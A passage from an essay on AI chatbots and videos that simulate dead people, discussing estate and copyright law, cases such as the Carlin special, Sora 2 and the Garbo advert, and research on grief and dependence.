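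Haneman's proposal also leaves the decision with the estate. If Anna had appointed Nina as her executor, Nina would have the right to request deletion but no reason to use it. The right would enforce Anna's wishes only if the law required the executor to follow Anna's letter or allowed someone else to make the request. A year is also a short time to request deletion, because a family may not discover an old account or learn that simulation is possible until much later.

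"Governing Ghostbots" (2023), by Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey, examines digital recreations of the dead from a British perspective. They use "ghostbots" for all such recreations, from chatbots to holograms, and consider harms to privacy, reputation and property. They focus mainly on post-mortem privacy, meaning a person's control over their reputation, dignity and secrets after death. British data protection law covers only the living, and Britain has no general right of publicity for heirs to inherit. The original version of New York's statute, which they also discuss, focused too narrowly on performers to protect most people.

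They suggest that people could put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills. The clause would be clear and easy to add, and few families would have to guess what someone wanted. But it would be hard to make binding. A will disposes of property, and courts don't usually treat a general wish about other people's behaviour as an enforceable gift. Unless a statute gives the clause legal force, it may have little more effect than Anna's letter.

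With a lawyer's help, Anna could strengthen her request by leaving Nina her savings on the condition that Nina never simulates her. If Nina did, the money would go to a cousin. Courts often uphold clear conditions of this kind, and the cousin would have a reason to enforce it. But the cousin would first have to find out about a private conversation on Nina's phone. Many parents would also reasonably not want their last message to a daughter to be a threat.

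### A chatbot made at home

Copyright law might still apply to Nina. She owns the phone, but the writer of a message normally keeps the copyright after sending it. In the United States and the European Union, that copyright lasts for 70 years after the writer's death. "Home at six" is too short to qualify, but a long message about Anna's first year of nursing probably qualifies. If Nina is the only heir, she now owns the copyright in Anna's messages. If her brother inherited it, he could complain that she copied them into the chatbot without permission.

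He would have a technical argument but very little to gain. Nina earns nothing from the copies, and they cost him no sales. American courts would consider both facts in deciding whether her copying was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some uses without permission. Copyright protects the words Anna wrote but not her style, so a new sentence that sounds like her would usually not infringe it. Anna could have left the copyright to a friend with instructions to refuse any simulation. Then, at least, the person most likely to want the chatbot would not have been the one with the power to object.

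The provider has more immediate control than any of these people. Its terms can forbid simulations of real people, restrict voice cloning or let it close Nina's account. But those terms are part of a contract between Nina and the company, which Anna never signed and her son normally can't enforce. The company may act on his complaint out of decency or fear of publicity, or it may reply that its customer has done nothing illegal.

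Nina can probably build and use her chatbot lawfully in almost all of these places, even though her mother refused. She would face stricter rules if she added Anna's voice and published the result, or if she turned it into a product. Lawmakers have good reasons to hesitate before going further. Enforcing a ban on private simulations would require someone to find out what mourners type when they are alone, and a court would have to distinguish Nina's chatbot from a daughter's imagined conversation with her mother in a diary. These are reasons to keep the courts out, but Anna's letter is still clear about what she wanted.

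## Whether an estate speaks for the dead person

Anna's relatives had almost no legal power over Nina's chatbot. The heirs of famous people often have much more, because they own the rights to a valuable name, voice and face. So a company that wants to simulate a dead film star asks the estate, and if the estate agrees, the company can announce that the family approves. Audiences may assume that the star would have agreed too. Sometimes that is true, but an estate can also agree for reasons unrelated to the star's wishes.

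### Trustee and owner

An estate can act as a trustee or as an owner. As a trustee, it must carry out the dead person's wishes, even if that costs it money. As an owner, it holds the person's likeness as property and may use it for its own purposes, much as someone who inherits a house can paint it a colour their parents hated. "Trustee" and "owner" here describe roles, not legal titles. An executor, for example, has legal duties but owes many of them to the heirs, who may want the best price for the likeness.

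An estate's consent is good evidence of what the dead person wanted only if the estate acts as a trustee. Suppose half of all dead performers would have agreed to a certain kind of simulation, and a careful trustee approves 80% of the simulations the performers would have accepted and 20% of those they would have refused. The trustee's approval then raises the chance that the performer would have agreed from 50% to 80%. An owner who mainly wants the fee might approve 90% of the simulations the performers would have accepted and 80% of the others. This owner's approval raises the chance only to about 53%.

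On the same invented figures, the owner's refusal is more informative than consent. If the owner refuses, the chance that the performer would have objected rises to about 67%, because an owner who turns down money often has a reason. But the reason isn't always the dead person's. An owner may refuse because the fee is too low or the simulation would compete with something the estate already sells.

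Most estates both represent the dead person's wishes and pursue their own financial interests, and outsiders rarely see which of these an estate was doing in a particular case. They can better judge if they know whether the estate can cite something the person said, and whether it has ever turned down a profitable offer for that reason.

### What estates want

An estate's most obvious interest is income. This matches the dead person's wishes if they hoped to provide for a family or a charity. Living actors also take jobs they find silly because they need the money, so a paid use isn't automatically a betrayal. But a living actor weighs the fee against the embarrassment, while heirs receive the whole fee and suffer only part of the embarrassment.

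An estate usually wants people to think well of the dead person, as the dead person did. But they can differ over what a good reputation is. A comedian may have wanted to offend people, while the heirs would find a gentler version of the comedian easier to license.

Estates also protect the privacy of the living. A widow may refuse to let a company use her husband's letters because they describe her illness, and he would probably have agreed with her. But if he had written a memoir about his violent brother and wanted everyone to read it, the brother's privacy would be a reason to suppress what the husband wanted to say.

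Finally, relatives want peace in the family. A son may drop his objection to a simulation of his mother because his sister badly wants it. His consent is little evidence of whether their mother would have liked the simulation. But she may well have cared more about her children getting on than about having her way, and if so, he is following one of her wishes by giving in.

### The George Carlin special

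In January 2024 the comedy podcast Dudesy released "I'm Glad I'm Dead", an hour-long special in which an imitation of the American comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008, commented on current events. The hosts, Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, presented their podcast as the work of an AI, also called Dudesy. At the start of the special, a voice claiming to be this AI said it had listened to all of Carlin's material and tried to imitate him.

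Carlin's estate sued on 25 January. The *Complaint for Damages* (2024), signed by the lawyer Joshua Schiller, makes three claims. Two are for violating Carlin's right of publicity, one under California's statute and one under its common law. The third is for copyright infringement, alleging that the producers copied Carlin's routines to train their software. The plaintiffs were Jerold Hamza, Carlin's long-time manager and now executor, and a company in Hamza's care. Carlin's daughter Kelly was not a plaintiff, though the lawyers quote her.

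The lawyers refer to the plaintiffs collectively as "George Carlin". This is ordinary legal shorthand, but it blurs the difference between harm to Carlin and harm to the people who own his work. The lawyers argue, as a trustee would, that Carlin might well have discussed the same topics if he were alive, but that "he would have had control over what those comments were". They also make an owner's complaint, that young people might hear the imitation first and never look for the real recordings, which would make the copyrights less valuable. Removing the special would satisfy both complaints, so the estate never had to choose between them.

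Soon after the estate sued, the producers changed their story. Their spokeswoman, Danielle Del, said Kultgen had written the entire script, PC Gamer reports. According to Popular Science, the producers described Dudesy as a fictional character but did not confirm whether they had used AI for the voice. Schiller said the estate did not know whether to believe them. If Kultgen did write the script, the copyright claim is much weaker, because a writer can learn a comedian's style without copying his recordings into a training set. The publicity claims would be largely unaffected, since they concern Carlin's name, image and voice. Who wrote the script makes little difference from Carlin's point of view, because he didn't approve it either way.

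The two sides settled within months, so no court decided whether the claims were sound. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, dated 18 June 2024, permanently bars the producers from posting the special and from using Carlin's image, voice or likeness in their content without the plaintiffs' written approval. The parties had asked the judge to treat uploads by other people as violations too, but she declined because they had given her no basis for binding people who were not in court. Dudesy had earlier taken down a similar imitation of the American football player Tom Brady after he threatened to sue, but someone else put it back on YouTube.

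Kelly Carlin welcomed the settlement, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *George Carlin estate settles with podcasters over fake special*. As far as anyone can tell, the estate's interests and George Carlin's agreed in this dispute. But the order lets the estate approve a new Carlin special on the same podcast. Nothing suggests that Hamza wants one, and clauses like this are normal in settlements. Still, if he approved one, his earlier lawsuit would not be evidence that George Carlin would have agreed.

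### King, Williams and Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which made realistic ten-second videos from written requests. OpenAI's "cameo" feature let living people record their face and voice for the Sora app and decide who could use them. Dead people had no equivalent protection, and users quickly made videos of John F. Kennedy, Princess Diana and Malcolm X. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fake footage of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. making racist remarks, stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police.

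Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father and said "it's NOT what he'd want". Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice agreed. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that Kelly Carlin was getting emails every day about videos of her father, George. OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures. The estate of a "recently deceased" public figure could ask OpenAI to block the likeness, but the company did not explain what "recently" meant, and King had been dead for 57 years.

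On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him at the estate's request. OpenAI now said that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" over their likenesses. It also let the estates of other historical figures ask for a block, as Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* notes, apparently even if the person had not died recently.

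The new rule still treated families and estates as the same. OpenAI said that families should have control, but it invited requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners". Robin Williams's rights belong to a charity, so on a strict reading the charity could have requested a block but his daughter Zelda could not, though OpenAI may have been more flexible in practice. Her statement was better evidence of his wishes than a request from the rights holder would have been. She knew him well, she was not asking for a fee, and her view fits the restrictions he wrote into his trust.

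OpenAI had already used an opt-out list for public figures in its image generator. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on that decision, explains that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" to need protection. That reason is sensible when the people on the list are alive and can object for themselves, but a dead person depends on somebody else to notice the problem, care about it and hold the right paperwork. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, on the University of Miami Law Review's website, objects that an opt-out makes estates do the policing. It also leaves people who have no estate unprotected.

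The rule did not last long. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, OpenAI said it tried to block all public figures except those using "characters", its new name for cameos. The page does not mention dead people or estates. Taken literally, it excluded all dead public figures, because they could not record a character, but OpenAI may not have meant that. The next day the company announced that it would close Sora to save computing power and narrow its focus, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that outside developers used. King's estate had negotiated with OpenAI about Sora, and its agreement did not bind the makers of other video generators.

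### Jennifer Crecente

Jennifer Crecente was an 18-year-old high school student in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew, received a Google alert about a new profile of her. Someone had used her full name and yearbook photograph to make a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to talk to. NDTV reports that the profile described her as a video game journalist and a "knowledgeable and friendly AI character". She was never a journalist, but her uncle Brian founded the video game news site Kotaku, which may explain the error.

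Drew Crecente told the Washington Post that he was looking for "a big flashing red stop button". His brother complained publicly, and Character.AI removed the chatbot impersonating Crecente's murdered daughter after hearing from the family, according to Fabbri, in *Father Shocked After AI Chatbot Impersonates Murdered Daughter*. The site had also hosted chatbots of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey (Fortune, 2025).

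The Crecentes had chosen how to speak publicly about their daughter Jennifer, but a stranger made a simulation of her that talked about video games. Each parent runs a charity against teenage dating violence, and her father founded his in her memory. They had no commercial interest in her likeness to protect, and they weren't trying to keep her out of public view.

Nobody knows what Jennifer would have thought about simulation, since in 2006 she had no reason to consider it. Her parents' refusal rested partly on a guess about her wishes and partly on their own claim not to encounter an imitation of their murdered daughter online. Either ground was enough to justify refusing. If they guessed wrong, a stranger lost an inaccurate chatbot, whereas wrongly giving permission would have let an invented Jennifer keep talking to people who never met her. So relatives can have enough authority to stop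 a simulation without having enough to approve one. The case would be harder if one of Jennifer's close friends had made the chatbot privately to mourn her.

Drew Crecente needed no licence or registration to get the chatbot removed, but he found it through an alert he had set up. A father without one might never have known the chatbot existed.

### When heirs disagree

Members of a dead person's family often disagree with one another. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate is a company that his children controlled together. In 2014 it sued one of them, Bernice King, for his Nobel Peace Prize medal and his travelling Bible. Her two brothers had outvoted her and wanted to sell both items, but she considered them sacred and refused to hand them over. The siblings settled in 2016 after former president Jimmy Carter mediated.

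A similar split also appeared over the use of King's voice. During the 2018 Super Bowl, the truck maker Ram ran an advertisement with a recording of one of his sermons. The estate's licensing company had approved it, but the King Center, which Bernice King runs, said publicly that neither she nor the center approves such uses. Elsewhere in the same sermon, King had criticised advertisers for getting people to spend too much on cars. Ram used King's own words for a purpose he had preached against, and a persona model could go further by generating new words in which he recommends the truck.

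A vote among heirs settles who may sign a contract, but it is evidence of the dead person's wishes only if the heirs were voting on what those wishes were. Suppose two sons want to license a simulation of their father because they need money, and their sister votes no because he once told her he would hate it. The estate has consented by two votes to one, but the only evidence of what the father wanted comes from the sister. Her report needs checking too, since she may have another motive, such as an old quarrel with her brothers.

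Requiring all the heirs to agree would protect the dead person's refusal even if only one heir remembered it. It would also let one resentful heir block a museum exhibit that everyone else, including the dead person, would have liked. A company could learn more by asking each heir separately what the person said about such uses, before any of them knows how much the company will pay. Heirs could still lie, but they would be answering a question about the dead person's wishes rather than their own.

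### Arguments for and against control by estates

Someone a company can identify has to act for the dead. Without the King estate's request, OpenAI might have left the grocery store videos up for months. Estates are also usually closer to the dead person than anyone else who might decide. The research on medical decisions found that relatives guess a person's wishes wrong quite often, but a video company knows far less about King than his children do, and it earns money from the people making the clips. Approving something degrading would also damage the reputation an estate depends on, so even a greedy owner has some reason to be careful.

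These arguments support letting estates object more than they support treating an estate's approval as the dead person's own. An estate has a conflict of interest whenever someone offers it money, and the people who control it know less about the dead person as time passes. Where the right lasts for decades, it may eventually pass in full to grandchildren who barely remember the person, or to a company that bought it and never knew them.

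The public also has a claim on historical figures. King is part of American history, and teachers, satirists and critics need to be able to portray him without asking his family's permission. When OpenAI gave families more control, Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, worried that this could also limit mockery of powerful people. For example, a dead president's estate could allow a film in which the president's double defends a war but block one in which the double admits to lying about it.

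This worry is reasonable, though a fake video of King robbing a shop is a poor example of what needs protection. Most criticism of a historical figure doesn't need a realistic replica, since a film-maker can hire an actor and a historian can quote the record. The public's claim is strongest when a simulation comments on what someone did in public life, and it grows as the people who knew that person die. That claim doesn't support the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, who had no public life.

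### Greta Garbo's advertisement

The film star Greta Garbo made her last film in 1941 and spent most of the years until her death in 1990 avoiding interviews and photographers. She used the alias Harriet Brown to avoid attention, and the company that holds her rights is named Harriet Brown & Company. On 30 September 2026, the Swedish company SKF released an advertisement in which an AI likeness of Garbo promotes its bearings. SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026) reports that her family approved it.

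SKF said it built Greta Garbo's face from written descriptions because of copyright in the old photographs and films, according to Reuters' *Swedish ball-bearing ad revives Greta Garbo with US, Chinese AI* (2026). It therefore mostly needed permission from her relatives, not film studios. The studios would hardly have acted as trustees for Garbo either, but avoiding them left fewer people who could refuse.

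Donaldson (2026) states her view of Garbo's wishes in her title, *Greta Garbo Would Hate the AI Version of Her Being Used*. Donaldson is probably right, but the evidence is less simple than Garbo's legend suggests. Garbo said she had never asked to be alone, only to be "let alone". She kept trying to make films after 1941, and in 1949 did screen tests for one that fell through for lack of money. As a teenager she had appeared in a short film promoting Swedish industry, including SKF. She doesn't seem to have objected to acting or advertising in themselves, but for decades she guarded her control over who could see her and when, and the advertisement takes that control away.

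Greta Garbo's great-nephew Craig Reisfield, one of three relatives who manage her legacy, knew her and found the AI version touching. In the remarks SmarterArticles relays, he praises its realism and says he would not rule out a film role for it, but he doesn't say that Garbo would have liked it. Those are an owner's reasons, and they add little to what her own behaviour suggests about her wishes. Reisfield's mother, Garbo's niece, inherited everything from her, which suggests that Garbo trusted her niece but doesn't show that she wanted the next generation to put her back on screen.

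Garbo left no known instructions about simulation, so her relatives could at least argue that she never refused it. If she had left a letter like Anna's, they could not argue that. As owners they could probably still sign the contract, but as trustees they would need good evidence that she had changed her mind. A company that had read the letter could not honestly present the family's approval to its audience as hers.

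## What bereaved users want and what helps them

Heirs like Garbo's base their claim to a persona model on rights they own, while bereaved users mostly base theirs on need, which is harder to check than a contract. Users may ask for one thing and be comforted by another during a conversation, and possibly neither will leave them better off months later. Suppose a widower asks a simulation of his wife whether he should have made her see a doctor sooner. A kind answer may comfort him that night, but if he asks every night for a year, the kind answers may be stopping him from putting the question aside.

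### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought people recovered from a death by detaching themselves from the dead person. Krueger and Osler (2022) explain in *Communing with the Dead Online* that writers often attribute this view to Sigmund Freud, who wrote about mourning in 1917. On this view, accepting that the relationship is over frees the mourner to form new ones. Using a persona model would then look like refusing to recover.

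In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman proposed an alternative called continuing bonds, in which a lasting inner relationship with the dead can be part of healthy mourning. A woman who asks herself what her dead father would say about her new job may still have accepted his death. Her relationship with him keeps changing as she gets older, so her mourning has no fixed end.

This theory gives persona models some support, but the bonds it describes consist mostly of memories and imagined replies. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, point out that mourning has traditionally turned an external relationship into an internal one. A simulation may change that process, because it gives the mourner something outside themselves to talk to. An interviewee in Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process* compares AI to the photographs and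 recordings that people use to relive contact soon after a death, when they don't quite believe the person has gone. A simulation differs from these because it can respond to what the mourner says.

Mourners can be diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder if, at least six or twelve months after a death (the main diagnostic manuals differ), they still have intense yearning, numbness or a lost sense of who they are, badly enough to disable them. About one bereaved person in ten develops it, according to *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023). Manevich and Haber cite a large meta-analysis in which the risk was higher after a sudden or violent death and after the loss of a child or partner. The strongest predictor was grief that began before the death, as it often does during a long illness.

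### The Boulder study

Manning and colleagues believe their study at the University of Colorado Boulder was the first to observe people trying out AI simulations of people they had lost. The 16 participants were between 22 and 50, and all had agreed beforehand to talk to such a simulation. Ten chose a grandparent. The others chose a parent, a stepfather, a brother or a friend, and nobody chose a partner or a child. Only two of the deaths had happened within the past year, and three were at least 20 years earlier.

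Each session took place over Zoom and lasted about an hour. A facilitator was on camera, and an off-camera operator passed on GPT-4's replies. Participants talked to two versions for about 20 minutes each, in random order, and then compared them in an interview. One version spoke in the first person, while the other spoke in the third person and introduced itself as a narrator, rather like a family archivist. Replies took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive, which limited a 20-minute chat to at most 20 replies. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to a simulation.

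Most of them preferred the first-person version. One man felt he was "actually talking with my grandpa". A 32-year-old woman said the conversation was giving her the closure she had badly needed. Another woman, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the simulation for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

The paper records exceptions to this preference, although CU Boulder's own account, *If you could chat with an AI ghost, what would you want*, describes it as holding "across the board". A woman who had lost her mother preferred the narrator because it felt less like an impersonation, and found the first-person version "almost too real". Another participant thought the narrator was more like her grandmother, who had tended to talk at her instead of with her. A third felt moved only once, when the narrator remarked that growing up fast hurts.

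Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. They forgave invented facts, but a wrong word could spoil the conversation. The participant who could not get back into the conversation with his simulated stepfather nearly ended the session after being called "champ", CU Boulder reports. "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore," he said. Another participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the software had come up with it. The question would suit almost anyone who looks after other people, so her reaction is better evidence of what she needed to hear than of how well the model simulated her family friend.

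The narrator's use of the third person did little to stop people from addressing it as the dead person. One man wrote to it, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path." The narrator described what his grandfather would have said, and the man replied that it sounded like his grandfather. Several participants addressed the narrator this way, but nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. One participant said she didn't see the chatbot as a person but still called it "you" because she was thinking about what she would ask the person. A provider that switches to the third person to protect vulnerable users should therefore not expect the switch alone to protect them much.

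Afterwards all 16 said they would use the technology again, according to CU Boulder. Some were uneasy about this. One woman worried that she would come to rely on the voice, and a man said he might not like the person he would become if he kept using it. But most of the fear was for other people, such as the brother who might question a simulation endlessly. This may be because the participants knew their relatives well, or because they found it easier to imagine weakness in someone else.

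A single session can't show whether any of this helped. The researchers did not measure anyone's grief before and after, or check months later whether the closure had lasted. They also had no comparison group, and an hour spent talking about a grandmother with a sympathetic listener might have helped without any simulation. A person checked every reply before it appeared, which most commercial services don't do. No participant had lost a partner or a child, so the study offers the least evidence about the mourners at highest risk of prolonged grief. The Boulder laboratory has since begun a study with mental health professionals.

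### People who used simulations on their own

Joshua Barbeau's conversations with a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, became widely known through a 2021 newspaper article by Jason Fagone. Barbeau used Project December, a service made by the video game designer Jason Rohrer. Fagone said in an Apple News interview that users could create a chatbot personality from a very small amount of text, so most of what the simulated Pereira said must have come from the language model's general training. Barbeau's case shows that someone can still want such a conversation eight years after a death, and that a crude simulation can be absorbing. It can't show how often such conversations go well, because newspapers choose stories for being unusual.

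Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots to cope with a death. Most of the chatbots were on Project December or Replika, an app that offers an invented companion. The researchers found seven ways of using them. Some people wanted a simulation of the dead person, while others wanted a listener, a friend, a romantic partner or a coach for their emotions. According to Manevich and Haber's summary, participants felt safe expressing their feelings, and some found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist or relative. Participants treated the chatbots as a temporary addition to human company.

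These interviews predate the spread of ChatGPT-style systems, and the researchers recruited partly in forums for chatbot users, which people who had tried a chatbot and hated it were less likely to visit. Still, the variety of uses matters, because a chatbot with no connection to the dead person may do just as well for a mourner who mainly wants someone to listen at three in the morning.

Rebecca Nolan's experience was much worse. Her father died when she was 14, and 15 years later, as part of a radio documentary, she trained a persona model with a cloned voice on recordings he had left. According to CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age*, she worked on it for three months, talked to it for about two hours and never used it again. At first she found it beautiful to hear him. But the model kept inventing memories, including a camping trip that never happened, and after an hour and a half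 the conversation became distressing. When she asked whether any part of her father was in there, the model replied that it was only an imitation and that it understood if she needed to walk away.

Before she built the model, Nolan used to imagine telling her father about her life and hearing his replies. She now feels that he has been "removed outside of me and lives inside of a computer". She already had a continuing bond, and the simulation damaged it. The model gave her what she had asked for and comforted her for over an hour, but she wishes she had never made it. One case can't show how common this is, but it gives people who already have a comfortable inner relationship with the dead a reason to hesitate before simulating them.

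### What people say they would want

Most people who imagine using a persona model dislike the idea. In a 2026 survey by Willful, a Canadian company that sells online estate planning, 75% of Canadians did not want a chatbot to capture their partner's memories and personality after death. In Ontario, 76% did not want this, and 6% said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one after*.

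Bereaved people may be more open than others to simulations of the dead. Empathy, an AI company, surveyed more than 6,000 people in Canada, the United States and Britain, and those who were grieving were more likely than others to consider using AI tools. Seven in ten grieving respondents felt that traditional services had not given them the support they needed. "AI tools" covers much more than simulations of the dead, and the company has an interest in the result. But it is believable that grieving people are more open to them, because someone whose partner is alive has to guess how they will feel later. Cheryl-Anne Cait, who studies bereavement at Wilfrid Laurier University, told CTV News that more people probably use chatbots that simulate the dead than admit it.

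People asked to explain their views mostly describe comfort. Participants in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) expected simulations to ease the shock of a sudden death, and some thought the technology would make them less afraid of dying. These hopes are a poor guide to the technology's effects. The low figures in the Willful survey are also poor evidence that simulations harm the people who choose them.

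### Dependence and the evidence over months

A persona model is available at any hour, usually answers at once and will talk about the dead person for as long as the user wants. A friend who has heard the same story ten times may change the subject or suggest going out. A mourner could therefore come to prefer the model to other people and lose the chance to learn to cope without it. Some researchers also think that prolonged grief involves the brain's reward system in ways that resemble addiction. Manevich and Haber consider it plausible, but not yet established, that repeated contact with a simulation could therefore strengthen the craving for the dead person.

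Frequent use doesn't by itself show dependence. Someone who talks to a simulation every day for a month after a funeral and then gradually forgets about it may have used it well. Li and Lan suggest more useful warning signs, such as having trouble stopping and persistently avoiding the facts of the loss. Cait's test is whether the user is still involved in their own life and family.

The closest thing to long-term evidence is a 2023 study by Kawashima, Kempe and Koga. Manevich and Haber report that bereaved people in the study who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead had more severe symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. The result fits the worry about dependence, but it concerns the wish for a bond rather than actual use, and people whose grief is worse may simply want such a bond more.

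There is also reason to doubt that easing loneliness will ease grief. Vedder, O'Connor and Boelen (2025), in *Emotional vs. social loneliness and prolonged grief*, followed bereaved people over time and found that symptoms of prolonged grief predicted later emotional loneliness, which is the lack of a close attachment, but emotional loneliness did not predict later grief. If that is right, a simulation could make a widow less lonely in the evenings, which would be worth something to her, but leave her grief as severe as before.

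In April 2026 Manevich and Haber still described the evidence on simulations of the dead as limited and preliminary. A useful trial would give some mourners a persona model, give others a chatbot that listens without imitating anyone, and ask a third group to write letters to the dead person. Researchers would then measure everyone's grief for at least six months. Long studies of mourners are possible. *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling* examined how a cohort's writing in an online memorial related to the severity of their grief over time.

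Children need separate study. Manevich and Haber cite clinicians who had strong reservations about offering AI tools to children who expect to lose a parent. Jack Manning, who led the Boulder study and lost a sister in childhood, told CU Boulder that it was a "very scary thought" to imagine ChatGPT answering an unsupervised 11-year-old as her late at night.

### Support for grief or a replacement for the dead

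There is little evidence about how simulations affect mourners, but philosophers have argued about what they could do. Krueger and Osler think they can help some people rebuild "habits of intimacy", the shared routines that shaped how the world felt to them. For example, a widower may have worked out what he thought of his day by talking to his wife about it. A chatbot that talks like her might restore some of that conversation, calm him before a difficult meeting as she used to, and let him feel that they are still spending time together. Krueger and Osler cite Eugenia Kuyda's chatbot of Roman Mazurenko. His friends told it about their problems at work, and his mother was grateful for it.

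Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano make the related case in "The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age" (2024) that a persona model can be an affective scaffold. An affective scaffold is something outside a person that helps shape or regulate their feelings, such as a favourite song or a religious ritual. Seen this way, a persona model seems less strange, since mourners have always relied on objects and other people. But a scaffold can also prolong harmful feelings, so calling a particular simulation a scaffold doesn't settle whether it helps.

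Patrick Stokes shares Adam Buben's worry about replacing the dead and gives two reasons why doing so would be wrong. We would be using the dead as a means of making ourselves feel better, and we would be implying that they were never irreplaceable, since anything that did the same job would have been good enough. Krueger and Osler notice a tension between these reasons. The first seems to assume that using someone's old messages amounts to using the person, which comes close to admitting that a chatbot made from the messages could stand in for them.

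Krueger and Osler draw on work by Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi to raise another worry, that grief has value even though it hurts. Kagan thinks it is better to be pained by the loss of someone we love than to be indifferent to it. Cholbi adds that grieving teaches us who we are without the other person. A simulation that took away all the pain might therefore deprive the mourner of something valuable, even if they felt fine. This is a good argument against a simulation that removes all the pain, but nobody in the Boulder study seems to have found one that does. It is also weaker for someone whose grief has been disabling for years.

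Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead with a chatbot would be wrong, but doubt that most users will do it. A chatbot offers only what they call thin reciprocity. A user can tell it about her day, but she notices that it has no day of its own to describe. They also compare the conversations to make-believe. Kuyda imagined she was talking to Mazurenko without believing it, much as people imagine conversations with the dead without any software.

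Krueger and Osler's reply to Buben and Stokes was stronger in 2022 than it is now. A provider could easily have a persona model start conversations and describe an invented afternoon, which would make its lack of a life less noticeable. Knowing that the model is a simulation may stop people from believing that the dead person is back, but it doesn't stop them from becoming dependent, any more than knowing the odds stops a gambler. Nolan always knew that the voice wasn't her father's, and it still hurt her. The reply is fairly good, but it doesn't answer the worry about dependence.

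### When the dead person refused

Krueger and Osler assume throughout that the dead person consented. Their case for simulations therefore doesn't settle whether Ruth's son may ignore her letter, even if he has slept badly since her death and believes that talking to her would help.

If Ruth's refusal counts for anything, his need can outweigh it only if the need is serious and the simulation is likely to help him more than anything she did not refuse. His need may well be serious, but the evidence that the simulation would help him more is poor. The Boulder participants liked hearing from their dead in the first person, but nobody has shown that it left them better off than other kinds of support would have.

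Ruth's son also has many alternatives. He can listen to her old voicemails or see a therapist. Xygkou and colleagues mention two well-regarded methods that come especially close to what he wants: writing letters to the dead and imagining a conversation with them under a therapist's guidance. Neither requires him to give her messages to a company, and Ruth would have had little reason to object to her son imagining her. He can also talk about her to a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be her.

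A bereaved person's strong desire for a particular remedy is weak evidence that it will work, especially when the remedy is also what they miss. He might reply that only her voice will help. He could be right, and he knows his own grief better than any researcher does, but Nolan thought something similar before she built her model.

For readers who think the dead can't be harmed or wronged, a modest chance of comfort might be enough, unless the son had made her a promise. Even they should hesitate for his sake, since he would be risking dependence for an uncertain benefit.

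His case would be strongest if he had disabling prolonged grief, established treatments had failed, and a therapist proposed a few supervised sessions. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* may discuss that use.

That 2026 paper discusses the prospects, ethics and governance of using simulations as part of treatment. In treatment, a need might justify overriding a mild refusal or one based on a mistake. Overriding a considered refusal like Ruth's would still be hard to justify while the treatment remained experimental. If it were ever justified, the permission would cover only those few sessions, and would not let her son keep a simulated mother on his phone permanently.

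A user's need counts for more when the dead person said nothing, because it then has to outweigh only the chance of an objection.

### When two mourners need opposite things

Mazurenko's mother was grateful for the chatbot, but some of his friends had serious reservations about talking to it. Manning and colleagues expect similar disagreements within families, where one member may find comfort in a simulation that another sees as a violation of the dead person's dignity.

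Suppose a mother dies without having said anything about simulation. Her elder daughter wants to talk to a persona model of her, and the younger can't bear to hear it. Both can have what they need if the elder uses the model privately, without playing it at family gatherings or sending her sister extracts. The younger has a strong claim not to encounter the simulation, and the elder loses very little by respecting it.

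The case is harder if merely knowing that the model exists distresses the younger sister. Her distress matters, but so does her sister's at having to give the model up, and comparing the two may not settle the dispute. Siding with the more upset sister would also reward whichever of them described her pain more vividly. They would do better to ask what their mother would have wanted. If the younger sister remembers their mother saying that she would hate to be copied, that is a reason against keeping the model, however upset either sister is.

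The younger sister might instead want the model too much. If she can't accept the death and keeps asking why it happened, the elder sister has good reason not to share her login. The Boulder participant who feared for her brother would probably agree. But the elder sister can't do much more, since the younger can make her own simulation with a general chatbot in a few minutes. Staying in touch with her is likely to help more than trying to keep the technology from her.

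Relatives who share one model may need different things from it. An elder sister may need to hear that her mother forgave her for moving abroad, while the younger, who stayed and did the nursing, needs her mother to admit that the arrangement was unfair. Manning and colleagues warn that a simulation suited to one user can undermine another's experience. Separate versions would let each sister hear what she needs, but if the sisters compare conversations, they will find that their simulated mother has sided with each of them.

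## What makes a simulation faithful

Fidelity is how closely a persona model matches the person it represents, and a model can match some things about her while missing others. Suppose two sisters disagree, and each consults a simulation of their mother that takes her side. Both simulations could be accurate about how the mother talked to each daughter, since real mothers sometimes tell each daughter what she wants to hear. Both could still be wrong about what she privately thought.

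### Four kinds of fidelity

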